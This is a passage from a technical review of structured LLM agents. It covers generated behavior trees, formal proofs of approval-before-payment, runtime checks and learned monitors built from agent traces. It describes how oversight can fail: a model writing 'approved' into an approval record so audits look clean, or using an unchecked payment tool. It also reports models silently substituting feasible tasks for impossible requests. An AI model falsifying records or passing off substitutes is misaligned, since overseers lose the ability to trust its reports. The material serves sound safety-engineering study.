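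To help with that review, the shop could remove Check eligibility from the refund agent's actions and use a planner to search for a plan that issues a refund. No such plan exists if the precondition is in place, but if the designer forgot it, the planner returns the route around the check before any customer finds it. This works only for outcomes that somebody thinks to test, and a reviewer who had never considered an upgrade followed by a cancellation might not test it.

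## Language models that write the controller before it runs

Soteria verifies a plan in advance, but a language model still carries it out. A model can instead write the whole controller, usually a behavior tree, which ordinary code then runs with few or no further model calls. *Agents Play Thousands of 3D Video Games* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as using the model as an architect instead of an actor.

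The main attraction of writing the controller in advance is speed at run time. In *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision* (Adami, Tubaldo and colleagues, 2026), a model takes about 60 seconds to write a tree for a robot arm. That would be far too slow for choosing each movement, but the finished tree runs on the robot without the model and can recheck its conditions at high frequency.

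### From a request to a running tree

Suppose the shop wants a model to write its refund tree. A full pipeline has eight steps:

1. The designer describes the task in words, including the approval limit.
2. The designer supplies a library of permitted nodes, with the name, purpose and parameters of each. The model can arrange these nodes but can't change the code inside them.
3. The model writes a tree in a text format such as XML or JSON.
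4. A parser checks the syntax.
5. Another program compares each node with its contract, the library entry that defines how to use it. The program rejects unknown nodes and missing or unsuitable parameters.
6. A simulator runs the tree on test cases and compares the results with the intended ones.
7. If a check fails, the model receives the error and repairs the tree.
8. The agent's program loads the tree and starts ticking it.

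Many systems skip or combine steps. *As You Wish* (2026), which plans missions for farm robots, uses a compiler to build the tree from a simpler XML plan. Because the plan's structure is known in advance, the compiler can always produce a tree that the robot's software accepts.

Trees can be repaired without the model. *BTGenBot* (2024) corrected them by deleting unrecognized actions and extra parameters. Deleting these makes a tree valid but can remove an important step. If the model wrote "Verify eligibility" where the shop's library has "Order eligible?", deleting the unknown node would leave a valid tree that pays ineligible customers. Rejecting the tree and asking for another is safer.

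The program can also prevent syntax errors while the model is writing, by allowing only tokens that fit the format's grammar at each step. Sathi and Tiwari (2026) found in *ORDER* that this made their small models' trees worse, because the grammar pushed the models toward words that were legal at that point but didn't fit the intended plan. Forcing only the opening XML tag worked better, because it stopped the models from starting with an essay without restricting what they wrote afterward.

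A language model can also write the library of nodes. In *Does Research-Paper Context Improve LLM-Generated Quadruped Navigation?* (2026), a model writes nodes for a four-legged robot, and those that pass a validity check enter the library. A list of permitted nodes offers less protection in this case, because people may not have reviewed the code inside the nodes.

### Valid trees that do the wrong thing

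A refund tree that pays first and checks eligibility afterwards can have perfect syntax and contain only the shop's own nodes. It's therefore important to keep three properties apart:

| Property | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The tree parses | Run a parser that knows both the text format and the rules for trees |
| The tree uses only permitted nodes | Compare every node and its parameters with the library |
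| The tree does what the user asked | Run it and test the outcome, prove specific requirements, or have a person review it |

The first two checks are quick and give a definite answer, but the third is never complete. A simulation covers only the situations included in it. A verification tool such as *BehaVerify* can test a tree against requirements written in temporal logic, which describes what must happen always, eventually or before something else. However, somebody has to write the right requirements.

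Output that parses as JSON may still not be a usable tree. One of the models that Adami and colleagues trained produced valid JSON in every test, but 60% of its trees had missing or unsupported fields, and only 40% of the tasks succeeded. Another version always produced valid JSON but never a usable tree.

*MinionsLLM* (Garcia Rincon and Ferrante, 2025) gives the clearest example of a gap between the second and third properties. Its simulated robots collect good parts and scrap. After fine-tuning, a 12-billion-parameter model wrote only valid trees and never used an unknown node. When the task was to take scrap to a waste area, the robots picked up scrap with every tree the model wrote but never delivered any. They also failed at every delivery in a harder task that involved both good parts and scrap.

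Sathi and Tiwari found a similar gap when a robot had to move objects in a safe order under invented laws of physics. GPT-4.1, which hadn't seen these laws, wrote valid trees for 96% of 82 scenes but got the whole order right in only 22. A smaller model trained on the laws wrote valid trees for all 82 scenes but got the whole order right in only 50.

### PORTAL

Xu and colleagues built PORTAL for Yuan Meng Star, a Tencent platform where players create their own games. New games appear too quickly for developers to train or script a separate computer player for each one. PORTAL represents a computer player's policy as π = (Π, Θ, Φ). The language model writes only Π, the tree. Θ is the set of nodes that run neural networks, and Φ is the set of nodes that follow ordinary rules.

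A rule node might test whether an enemy is in view. Neural nodes handle skills that are harder to script, such as reaching a target while avoiding moving obstacles. Each uses a tiny network trained for one purpose, with a simple reward such as getting closer to the target. When the tree selects moving or shooting, the network controls how the agent does it.

The model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, receives a description of the game, the available nodes and a tactic in plain language. It writes the tree level by level from the root. If the format is wrong, the next prompt includes the tree and a list of its errors. PORTAL exports the finished tree as a file that the game server can load without recompiling.

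The model then uses results from play to revise the tree. PORTAL turns statistics such as kills, deaths and completed objectives into sentences. It can also draw a bird's-eye map of the match and have a second model that can interpret video rate the team on map control, adaptability, coordination, aggression and progress toward its goals. In each round, PORTAL generates several trees, tries them in the game and keeps the best.

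Xu and colleagues report two runs that optimized the time between kills. Over successive rounds, individual trees approached the best possible score, while the top trees performed consistently. The feedback seems to have helped the weaker trees more than the best ones. In another test, revisions guided by the second model's ratings improved all five ratings. This is weak evidence of better play, because the ratings were both the feedback and the measure of success.

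The evidence for "thousands" of games is also limited. Xu and colleagues show two policies playing nine shooters each, and base the broader claim on internal tests they could not present because of copyright. They report no win rates and no results for hand-written trees or other baselines. PORTAL shows that generated trees can run in commercial 3D games, but not how well they play compared with the alternatives.

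### BTGenBot-2

Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026) provide a more informative test in *BTGenBot-2*. They wanted a model small enough to run on a robot, so they fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter version of Llama. To build the training set, they took 594 trees from open-source robotics projects, removed the faulty ones, and had GPT-4o-mini write variations and matching task descriptions, which produced 5,204 examples.

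The benchmark has 52 simulated tasks, 32 in navigation and 20 in handling objects. Each model received a description of the task and the list of permitted actions, but no example tree. Three experts also judged, by majority vote, whether each tree's structure and logic matched the description. The table shows results without error recovery, converted from the published percentages into numbers of tasks.

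| Model | Valid syntax | Only permitted actions | Experts approved | Succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BTGenBot-2 | 50 | 52 | 49 | 44 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 45 | 48 | 45 | 37 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 43 | 46 | 42 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 43 | 47 | 42 | 34 |
| Original BTGenBot | 41 | 33 | 24 | 30 |

BTGenBot-2 failed eight tasks, but only two of its trees had invalid syntax and none used a forbidden action. At least six failures therefore came from trees that passed both automatic checks. The original BTGenBot used unlisted actions in 19 trees, which Izzo and colleagues attribute to training examples that didn't include a list of actions.

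The larger models did worst on the 16 hard tasks, which involved unfamiliar actions, recovery from faults and more complex reasoning. GPT-5 Thinking completed 5 of these, compared with 12 for BTGenBot-2. Familiarity with the format explained part of the difference. With one example tree in the prompt, GPT-5 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.1 each completed 44 of the 52 tasks, compared with 48 for BTGenBot-2. The general models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

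Izzo and colleagues' main success rates, 90% without an example and 98% with one, include error recovery. Before execution, a validator rejects faulty trees and has the model write new ones. During execution, if an action fails and the tree's own fallbacks can't fix the problem, the program requests a new subtree from the model. Together, these mechanisms added three successes without an example and three with one. The rates therefore don't reflect only trees written in advance, because the model could also write new subtrees during the task.

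BTGenBot-2 took an average of 5 to 11 seconds to write a tree, depending on difficulty, on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. On real robots, it completed 17 of the 18 easy tasks, and all 18 with error recovery.

### Trees written against a contract

Fine-tuning limits a model to the kinds of behavior trees in its training data. Salfity, Anderson and Pryor (2026), in *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent*, instead used a general coding agent that queries the robot's server for a contract. The contract lists the available skills, the permitted control nodes, and optional templates for common patterns. One template has the robot search several places in turn and pick up the object where it finds it.

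The agent writes a tree and submits it to the robot, which checks that the tree parses, uses only permitted nodes and supplies parameters of the right type. If the tree fails, the agent receives the specific errors and can retry up to five times. The agent can't bypass this check, because the robot's software controls execution.

Salfity and colleagues ran 110 simulated tasks, 60 with standard instructions and 50 with varied wording. A typical task was to search the pantry and then the fridge for bread, and put it on a table if found. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4, a smaller open model, with and without the templates. A program determined success by comparing the simulated world before and after each run.

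| Model | Templates | Passed the checks | Failed while running | Finished with the wrong result | Succeeded |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sonnet 4.6 | No | 110 | 7 | 2 | 101 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 110 | 4 | 0 | 106 |
| Gemma 4 | No | 105 | 37 | 13 | 55 |
| Gemma 4 | Yes | 101 | 8 | 2 | 91 |

Without templates, 105 of Gemma's trees passed the checks, but only 55 completed the task. Many failures occurred in searches, where the tree needs a fallback to try the next place. In the standard tasks that required finding an object and then placing it somewhere, Gemma's success rate was 0% without templates and 58% with them. The checks confirm that "pick up" is a permitted skill, but they don't test whether the robot's hand is empty when the tree calls that skill. Checking preconditions, as Soteria does, might catch some of these errors before the robot moves.

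The baseline in this test also had the contract but not the templates, so the experiment measures how much the templates help. It does not measure how much the agent gains from querying the robot for its skills instead of reading them in a prompt.

In tests on a real wheeled robot, both models eventually produced valid trees for all 14 tasks, and most of the trees worked. The templates made little difference in these tests. One tree made the robot spin continuously when the instruction was to pan back and forth, and checking node names and parameters could not detect this mistake.

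Salfity and colleagues also gave the agent ten requests that the robot had no skills for. In simulation, Sonnet declined seven and Gemma five, and on the real robot both declined seven. In most of the other cases, the agent wrote a valid tree for a similar task that the robot could do. For a request to call an elevator, for example, the tree might drive the robot somewhere and wait. A strict library prevents the robot from attempting actions outside it, but the model can still substitute actions from the library that don't fulfill the request.

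### Searching over candidate trees

Most of these systems write one behavior tree and revise it if something goes wrong. *Behavior Tree Generation with LLM-MCTS-BT as a Pre-Planner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead explores many versions with Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from Go programs. Each position in the search is a complete behavior tree, and each move is an edit to that tree.

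The search starts from a simple sequence. A language model suggests edits, such as replacing a node with a subtree, adding a fallback or inserting a condition. To decide which version to explore next, the program calculates a score for each:

*Q*/*N* + *C*√(2 ln *N*ₚ / *N*)

*Q* is the total value found through that version, *N* is the number of times the search has visited it, and *N*ₚ is the same count for the version it was edited from. The first term favors versions that have done well, the second favors versions the search has rarely tried, and the constant *C* sets the balance between them.

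During the search, a language model rates each tree from −2 to 2 on seven criteria, including correctness, safety and modularity, and the program uses the weighted average as the tree's value without running the tree. This takes fewer resources than testing trees by playing a game, as PORTAL does, but the search may favor trees that the model rates highly and that don't work.

Wang and colleagues ran the final trees on 40 household tasks in ALFWorld. The trees completed 82.5% of the tasks when the model had full information about the environment and 75% when it didn't. The best baseline wrote a tree after seeing one example and an expert's solution to follow, and completed 70% and 65%. The best baseline without an expert's solution completed 42.5% and 25%. Searching helped, but it uses many more model calls than writing one tree, and the published comparison doesn't show how the baselines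 would do with as many attempts.

### What reviewers miss

A behavior tree is easier to inspect than a neural network, and the shop can read it before any customer is affected. But the results from *BTGenBot-2* suggest that reading a tree isn't enough to tell whether it will work. The experts approved 49 of the model's trees, but only 44 succeeded. For the original BTGenBot, they approved 24 and 30 succeeded. If the experts judged the same trees that ran in the simulator, they approved at least five of BTGenBot-2's trees that failed and rejected at least six of the original's that worked. Some of the disagreement may reflect different standards, since a badly organized tree can still reach its goal and a sensible one can fail because of a small detail.

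Larger trees are probably harder to review. The shop's refund tree has 15 nodes. In Adami and colleagues' tests, on tasks such as stacking one block on another, trees averaged about 30 nodes when their own model wrote them, 52 with Gemini 3 Flash and 64 with GPT-5. The largest tree in Izzo and colleagues' training data had 157 nodes. They don't report whether the experts made more mistakes on larger trees.

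Sathi and Tiwari had an operator check each tree before a simulated robot arm ran it. In one case, the model put a grey cylinder first instead of third and made moving a blue disc a separate task, when the robot should have moved it only if it blocked another object. After one correction, the model produced a tree that worked, and they report the same result for the other cases where an operator made a single correction. But the model could fix this tree easily because the operator had already found the errors and told it the entire correct order and where the disc belonged.

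Salfity and colleagues suggest having the agent summarize its tree in plain language for the user, though they haven't tested this. A summary would be quicker to read than the tree, but it might describe the intended behavior instead of what the tree does. Reviewers could learn more about the refund tree by running it on a few awkward cases, such as an ineligible order or a failed payment, and checking the recorded actions.

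### Losing the model's judgement at run time

Once the shop has a good tree, it can handle thousands of requests without paying for a model to choose each step. The control flow is also repeatable, since the same sequence of node results always leads to the same branches. But a tree that lacks the eligibility check would skip it for every customer, whereas a model in a loop might skip it only occasionally. The consistent mistake is easier to reproduce and fix, though.

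These savings depend on reusing the tree. Salfity and colleagues' system writes a new one for each instruction, which took Sonnet 50 to 70 seconds, including the time to read the contract. In preliminary tests with the contract already loaded, writing a tree took 5 to 10 seconds. The wait is acceptable before a robot starts a long job, but a customer who changes a request several times would wait after each change.

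The larger drawback is that the tree can respond only to things its nodes can detect. Like any fixed controller, it can recover from a wrong order number only if it has a branch for that, which the model must have included when it wrote the tree.

A designer can keep some of the model's judgement at run time by letting selected leaves call the model. The café robot of Wake and colleagues does this, and a model also wrote its tree in advance. A generated refund tree could likewise call a model to read messages. This brings back some of the delay and unpredictability, but only in those leaves.

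## What an authored structure can guarantee

A fixed structure, whether a designer or a model wrote it, makes the possible sequences of actions predictable. The model's choices within those sequences can still be wrong. The refund agent is small enough that we can prove exactly what follows from its structure and see which assumptions the proof depends on.

### A proof that approval comes first

Suppose a customer requests $400 and the shop requires staff approval above $100. The proof needs two assumptions about the shop's code:

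1. The program runs the refund tool only if the approval record for this request reads "approved".
2. Only code writes to that record. The record starts empty, and the code changes it to "approved" only after a member of staff has approved the request from their own account.

A run consists of steps. In each step the model outputs something, and the program either runs one tool or rejects the output. The claim is that two statements hold after any number of steps *n*:

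- (a) If the record reads "approved", a member of staff has approved the request.
- (b) Every refund so far came after that approval.

Both hold at *n* = 0, because the record is empty and no money has moved. Now suppose they hold after *n* steps. The next step can go three ways:

- **The program runs Issue refund.** By assumption 1, the record already read "approved", so by (a) a member of staff had approved the request. This keeps (b) true, and (a) stays true because the record hasn't changed.
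- **The program runs Get approval.** By assumption 2, the record changes to "approved" only if staff approve, so (a) stays true. No money moves, so (b) does too.
- **The program runs another tool or rejects the output.** Neither the record nor the list of refunds changes.

By induction, both statements hold after every step. The model's output only determines which of the three cases applies, and the proof covers all three, so it holds even if the model is confused or a customer has manipulated it.

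A plain agent loop would have the same guarantee if its refund tool contained the same check, because the proof doesn't rely on states, branches or plans. The three game architectures are ways of organizing such checks, and they help more when many steps depend on each other or when the designer also wants to know that the agent will finish.

### How the proof fails

Suppose the shop adds a tool for goodwill payments and nobody adds the approval check to it. Assumption 1 no longer covers every way of paying a customer. The proof now has a fourth case, in which money moves without the program reading the record, and (b) fails. This may happen even if the model isn't trying to avoid the rule and just picks the tool whose description fits best. The safest place for the check is therefore the payment service, which every tool has to go through.

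Assumption 2 fails if the model fills in the record. Suppose a staff member emails, "I'll look at approving this tomorrow", and the model enters "approved". Statement (a) is now false, and (b) fails too, because the case for Issue refund relied on (a). It is still true that no refund comes before a *record* of approval, but this makes the error harder to detect, because anyone who later audits the records will find an approval before every payment.

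Even with both assumptions, an agent that never pays anyone satisfies the proven rule. Verification researchers call this kind of rule a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. A liveness property, such as every valid request eventually receiving a refund, needs a separate argument and usually stronger assumptions, for example that staff answer their messages.

### What designers can check in advance

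Many checks on a state machine can be done by following its transitions. To find the reachable states, a program starts at Find order and follows every transition until it finds no new states. To check whether a forbidden sequence is possible, it can remove the "Approved" transition and search again using only the transitions open to a $400 request, much as the planner searched for a route around the eligibility check.

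The same diagram gives a bound on the number of steps. The refund machine has no cycles, and its longest route, from Find order to Closed, has five transitions. If the shop adds a state that asks the customer a question and returns to Find order, the machine has a cycle and no bound. Limiting the agent to three questions restores a bound of 11 transitions, because each question adds two.

These bounds limit neither time nor the number of model calls inside a state. A machine can wait in Get approval forever, and StateFlow's household agent got stuck repeating itself inside a single state. Colledanchise and Ögren derive time bounds for behavior trees by assuming a time limit for each part. If one subtree always succeeds within time τ₁ and another within τ₂, a sequence of the two succeeds within τ₁ + τ₂, provided the second can't undo what the first achieved. A fallback has the same bound if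 the second subtree always leaves the system where the first can succeed. In their example, a humanoid robot needs at most 10 seconds to sit up, 4 to stand and 10 to walk home, so it gets home within 24 seconds from any starting position.

They also prove a result that is useful when part of a tree is unpredictable. For example, a robot's tree might be a sequence whose first subtree guards the battery and whose second does the robot's work. The first subtree takes over when the charge falls to 20% and drives the robot to its charger, which uses at most 10 percentage points. The second subtree can be anything that changes the state by less than 5 units per step, because the charge is then still above 15% when the first subtree takes over, which is enough to reach the charger.

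A language model could run the second subtree without affecting this guarantee, but the guarantee depends on the limit on step size. A battery drains gradually, so the guard can trigger in time. A refund goes from unpaid to paid in one call, so an action like this has to be checked before it runs.

### Checking behavior trees automatically

For larger trees, a program called a model checker can search the possible executions. *BehaVerify* translates a tree, a description of its environment and a list of requirements into input for the model checker nuXmv. nuXmv then either confirms each requirement or returns a counterexample, a sequence of ticks that breaks it. Where the description allows several values, nuXmv explores all of them. A designer can therefore represent a language model as a node that may return any of its permitted answers, and a requirement that passes will hold whichever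 of those answers the language model gives.

The tool's introductory example is a drone that moves freely in four directions on a grid. The drone fails the requirement that it always eventually reaches its goal, because it could fly north and south forever, but it meets the weaker requirement that the goal always remains reachable. A refund agent whose model may keep asking questions would get the same two results, because it could always close the case but might never do so.

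To make the search faster, the tool treats a whole tick as one step. On an artificial tree with 2,055 nodes, it checked one requirement in about 2 seconds and another, in a different logic, in about 154 seconds. When it modeled each node visit separately, even the easier requirement exceeded the five-minute limit at 519 nodes. The faster method depends on variables having a limited number of values. It also assumes that the world doesn't change during a tick, which is a poor assumption if the tree waits three seconds for a language model. Calling the model asynchronously therefore makes the tree easier to verify as well as faster.

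The tool's developers found a bug in a drone's behavior tree that they had recreated from earlier research. The drone was supposed to land when its battery became critical. But the tree used nodes with memory, so if the drone was already responding to a low battery, the tree could resume that response without checking whether the battery had become critical. The original researchers had verified other requirements but hadn't written one about the battery, an omission like the missing eligibility rule in the planning example.

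*BehaVerify* can also check trees that contain small neural networks. In one test, a network steered a drone around 22 obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid. Its input was the drone's position and the goal's position, which gives 10,000 combinations, so the tool ran the network on every one and stored the answers in a table. The developers tested two networks, one with 100% accuracy on its training data and one with 99.95%. Neither steered the drone into an obstacle, but the second could get stuck repeating a useless action and never get the drone to its goal. This method gives exact results, but it can't work for a language model that reads customers' messages, because nobody can list every possible message. The designer has to allow for every answer the model might give instead, which makes it harder to prove that the agent will achieve anything.

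*On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification* (Biggar, Zamani and Shames, 2020) proved that changing a module has no wider effects than changing a single action, and that the modules of a behavior tree are exactly its subtrees. If the shop replaces "Ask staff for approval" with a larger subtree, it can check the new part against what the rest of the tree requires of it, instead of verifying the whole tree again. The tree still depends on shared data, so if the new subtree writes the approval record differently, the shop also has to check everything that reads it.

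Some requirements are easier to check while the system runs. *Formalizing the Execution Context of Behavior Trees for Runtime Verification* (2021) describes a way to turn requirements written in restricted English into monitors that run alongside a robot's behavior tree. The requirements can include deadlines, such as heading for the charger within 30 seconds of a low-battery signal. A similar monitor could alert the shop when a request has waited too long for approval, a delay that no diagram can rule out.

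### Trees, state machines and memory

*An expressiveness hierarchy of Behavior Trees and related architectures* (Biggar, Zamani and Shames, 2021) showed that the earlier result, that behavior trees and state machines can reproduce each other's executions, holds only if the tree can store information in extra variables.

They describe any controller as a function *f*: Σ\* → *A*, which takes the sequence of all inputs so far and returns an action. A controller is reactive if only the latest input matters, so that *f*(*x*₀, …, *x*ₙ) = *r*(*x*ₙ) for some function *r*. A tree without extra variables or memory is reactive, because every tick starts at the root. A state machine isn't, because its current state depends on earlier inputs. Their results put the structures in this order:

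plain trees ⊂ trees with memory nodes ⊂ trees with variables = state machines

Each ⊂ means that the structure on its right can produce everything the one on its left can, and more. The first kind is not enough for the refund tree. To avoid paying twice, the tree needs the condition "Outcome recorded?", which reads an extra variable that an earlier action wrote.

A designer can convert any state machine into a tree by storing the number of the current state in a variable and writing one branch per state. Biggar and colleagues point out that the result is harder to read than the original, because the order of the branches no longer matters and no branch makes sense on its own. They compare it to an old result that programmers can remove every "goto" from a program by adding variables, which also removes any structure the program had. They suggest that a state machine may be clearer where behavior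 depends heavily on the past.

This affects guarantees as well as style. Once a tree relies on stored variables, its diagram no longer shows which sequences are possible, and anyone proving a property of the tree has to consider everything that can write to those variables. If a language model can write to them, the proof has the same problem as the one for the refund agent without assumption 2.

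### What remains unpredictable

The refund proof covers only the order of two events, not their content. Staff might approve $400 and the model then enter $4,000, and the approval would still have come first. The shop can prevent this by storing the approved amount and having the refund tool read it from the record instead of from the model. It can't do the same for the message to the customer. Transition rules can't stop a model in Notify customer from promising a second refund or giving a false reason for a rejection.

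Transitions are also unpredictable if a model judges them. Suppose the agent relies on six such judgments per request, such as whether the customer wants a refund or an exchange and whether the message describes a fault. If each is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, all six are right with probability 0.98⁶, or about 89%. Out of 10,000 requests, about 1,140 would take at least one wrong branch. For all six to be right 99% of the time, each would have to be right about 99.8% of the time.

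The figures are illustrative, and real errors probably cluster on the same confusing messages. Without assuming independence, the chance that all six are right ranges from 88%, if the errors never coincide, to 98%, if they always do. An enforced constraint doesn't improve these odds, but it still prevents an unapproved refund, even on a wrong branch.

Finally, the records may not match the world. In *SafeOrchestrate*, Ashfaq, Sadik and colleagues (2026) describe a system that controls devices such as lamps and conveyor belts from plain-language instructions. It checks each proposed action against the devices' state, but it reads that state only once per goal. They therefore claim only that the action was permitted under the state the system read, not that the state was still current or that the device did what it was told. The refund agent has the same weakness if a bank reverses a charge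 just after the eligibility check.

Their guarantee has another gap when a rule triggers several actions at once. The system then checks only the rule's own condition, whereas it would test a single action against all the other rules and any safety constraints.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single layer of checks can be enough, because the relevant facts become available at different times. A care robot's plan can be compared with the rules before the robot moves, but checking whether a room is closed today requires sensor data, and safe movement can only be checked while the robot is moving. For the shop, the equivalents are the refund policy, the order's current status and whether the payment arrived. They argue convincingly that each check must wait until its facts are available,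 but their claim that the architecture must have three layers is weaker, since they accept that one component could contain all three stages.

### How much enforcement changes in practice

In *Physical Agentic AI*, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) compared telling a model the rules with enforcing them. A language model planned missions for two pairs of robots. In the first, a simulated drone searched for a victim and a rover then drove to the position it reported. In the second, a humanoid loaded objects onto a four-legged robot, though the main test used software in place of the robots. Each pair had 20 scenarios, eight with a deliberate fault, such as an unavailable robot, a destination outside the permitted area or a corrupted position.

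The study compared four versions of the system, all using GPT-5.4-mini. The first gave the model no list of the robots' skills, the second added the list, and the third added the rules for combining skills. The fourth used the same prompt as the third, but ordinary code checked every step just before a robot carried it out. The code and the prompt took their rules from a single specification, so the two sets of rules couldn't differ.

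| Version | Invalid steps sent, drone and rover | Invalid steps sent, humanoid and quadruped | Faults blocked, each pair |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No skill list | 53% | 94% | 0 of 8 |
| Skill list | 23% | 29% | 0 of 8 |
| Skill list and rules | 23% | 26% | 0 of 8 |
| Same prompt, with checks | 0% | 0% | 8 of 8 |

The skill list raised the share of the drone and rover's planned steps that used real skills and valid details from 51% to 96%. Adding the rules to the prompt made almost no further difference to what reached the robots. To rule out luck in the planning, Liu and colleagues also ran one set of plans for the second pair with and without the checks. Nine of 35 steps were invalid and still went through without the checks, while no invalid steps went through with them.

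In the drone and rover simulation, all eight faulty steps went through when nothing enforced the rules, and six of them made a robot move. The other two failed only because the navigation software rejected the malformed destination. In one type of fault, the drone found the victim but transmitted a corrupted position. The model then estimated a position from the surrounding text and sent the rover there.

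Giving the model more information also made some mistakes harder to notice. When a user asked for a red cube to be moved to a nonexistent "rooftop helipad", the model without a skill list invented a skill, which any check of names would catch. The model with the full list and rules silently substituted a valid location. The code blocked this plan because it also checked that the destination matched the user's request.

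The 0% is close to what the design ensures, since the code checks for the kinds of fault that were tested. With so few steps, the true rate could still be as high as 8% for the first pair and 10% for the second. The 23–29% is more informative, but two in five test scenarios contained a fault, so it doesn't predict how often failures occur in normal use. Some of these failures happened because the model lacked information. The victim's position didn't exist when the model made its plan, so no prompt could have specified whether that position would be valid. A prompted constraint can fail because the model doesn't follow it or because the facts arrive too late, and a check at the moment of action addresses both problems.

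Checks during a long action are less reliable than checks before it. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 randomized simulations of agents with a separate control layer. The layer stopped 96.2% of unauthorized actions. When conditions changed after an action had started, it reduced the share of runs that continued unsafely from 100% to 22.2%. This is still well short of a guarantee, because the layer first had to detect that something had changed.

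The wider evidence is limited. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce rules for language model agents, and finds that run-time monitoring is the most mature form of enforcement. In one study of household agents, monitoring cut unsafe actions by about 65%. But such guarantees covered only single steps or short stretches of a task, and blocking individual unsafe actions does not ensure a safe outcome.

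Dantas and colleagues consider specification the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into the planning language PDDL had the right meaning. This supports Soteria's use of human reviewers for its rules and suggests that a shop shouldn't let a model turn its refund policy into code unsupervised. However, Dantas and colleagues gave the evidence for seven of nine main claims the lowest rating, so these percentages could change considerably with further research.

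### Logs and learned monitors

Named states also make an agent easier to supervise. A plain loop leaves a long transcript, and someone who wants to know why a customer received $400 has to read it. The refund machine can log each transition with its cause, for example "Get approval → Issue refund, approved by J. Smith at 14:02". The shop can then count the requests waiting in each state, or list every refund that skipped approval because the amount was small. A behavior tree can log what each node returned on every tick, but at one tick a minute most entries will be identical, so recording only changes makes sense.

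An agent without an authored structure can get some of this benefit afterwards. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built state machines from records of past runs. They reduced each message to an activity, such as the name of the tool it called, and made one state for each activity plus a start state. They added a transition between two states if one activity directly followed the other, but left out most pairs that occurred only once. Across 12 public datasets, this produced machines with 7 to 43 states in a fraction of a second.

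A single machine built from the customer service runs of four language models could replay the runs of each. This suggests that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the sequence of activities more than the choice of model does. A team that changes models might therefore be able to keep using the same monitor.

Cho and colleagues then used the machines to predict failure. On one set of customer service tasks, a classifier scored 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every failed run ranks above every successful one. But it used complete runs, when it is too late to step in. A simpler monitor for a coding agent flagged runs that kept cycling through a few states, on average 32% of the way through the run.

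That monitor caught 95.5% of failures, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct, but it is less useful than these figures suggest because 84.3% of all runs failed. Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.904, while flagging every run would have scored 0.914. A quarter of the way through a run, its features ranked failing runs above successful ones only moderately well, scoring 0.66 on the same scale as before.

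A learned machine also describes what the agent usually does, which may differ from what it is allowed to do. If the refund agent had often skipped the eligibility check, the machine would include that shortcut and treat it as normal. And because each state records only the last activity, the machine doesn't distinguish between a small refund that goes straight from the eligibility check to payment and a large one that does the same without approval. A learned monitor can point staff to unusual cases, but the shop still needs the authored rule to stop the payment.

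## Measured effects of structure on task success and cost

The refund proof shows that approval comes before payment, but only measurement can show how many valid refunds the agent completes and what each one costs. StateFlow's gains over ReAct were measured with models from late 2023 and may be different with newer ones. Several teams compared structured and unstructured agents in 2026 using more recent models, and their results conflict.

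### The same procedure in a graph or in a prompt

Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026) report the strongest result against structure in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 three customer service procedures, each written as a flowchart whose nodes are steps in a conversation. The flowcharts for travel booking and Zoom technical support had 14 nodes each, and the one for insurance claims had 55.

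In one condition, LangGraph kept track of the current node and added only that node's instructions to the prompt. Where the flowchart branched, the program made an extra call to the model to choose the branch. In the other condition, the prompt contained the whole flowchart and the model worked out which step it had reached. Even the insurance flowchart was only about 4,000 tokens.

Claude Sonnet also played the customers and scored every conversation from 1 to 5 on five criteria. There were 200 conversations per condition for each procedure. One criterion, task success, measures whether the agent followed the procedure to an end point, and a score of 3 or less counted as a failure. The other figures in the table are averages per conversation.

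| Procedure | Method | Failures | Model calls | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Travel | LangGraph | 24% | 10.8 | 17,645 | $0.077 |
| Travel | Whole procedure in prompt | 11.5% | 8.7 | 27,687 | $0.103 |
| Zoom | LangGraph | 9% | 9.4 | 12,517 | $0.054 |
| Zoom | Whole procedure in prompt | 0.5% | 6.9 | 21,429 | $0.076 |
| Insurance | LangGraph | 17% | 17.3 | 42,876 | $0.174 |
| Insurance | Whole procedure in prompt | 5% | 10.0 | 68,132 | $0.223 |

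The model failed less often on all three procedures when it could see the whole procedure than when it used LangGraph. The whole-procedure method cost about 30% to 40% more because LangGraph used shorter prompts, although LangGraph made 1.2 to 1.7 times as many calls.

A Claude judge may give higher scores to text that Claude wrote with fewer restrictions, so Dennis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score all 1,200 conversations again. With the Claude judge, the whole procedure had scored higher than LangGraph in all 15 comparisons (five criteria for each of three procedures). With GPT-4.1, it scored significantly higher in 11, and LangGraph never scored significantly higher. The advantages in task success, accuracy and consistency remained on all three procedures. The advantage in naturalness mostly disappeared, and LangGraph scored slightly higher at handling changes and surprises on two of the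 three.

Dennis and colleagues think LangGraph did worse because a model that is given only one node at a time writes replies that fit that node but not the whole conversation. Each choice of branch also adds a chance of error. If the model picks the wrong type of insurance claim at the start, it then asks the wrong questions and reaches the wrong decision about coverage.

### Limits of the LangGraph comparison

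This experiment tested a weak kind of structure. LangGraph restricted the model to listed branches, but the model still chose which one applied. The agent had no tools and moved no money, so there was no hard rule for code to enforce. None of the simulated customers tried to talk the agent into breaking a rule, either. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that external control may still help less capable models and agents that use tools.

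The comparison also changes two things at once, since LangGraph both tracked the current step and hid the rest of the procedure from the model. A designer could track the step and still show the model the full flowchart.

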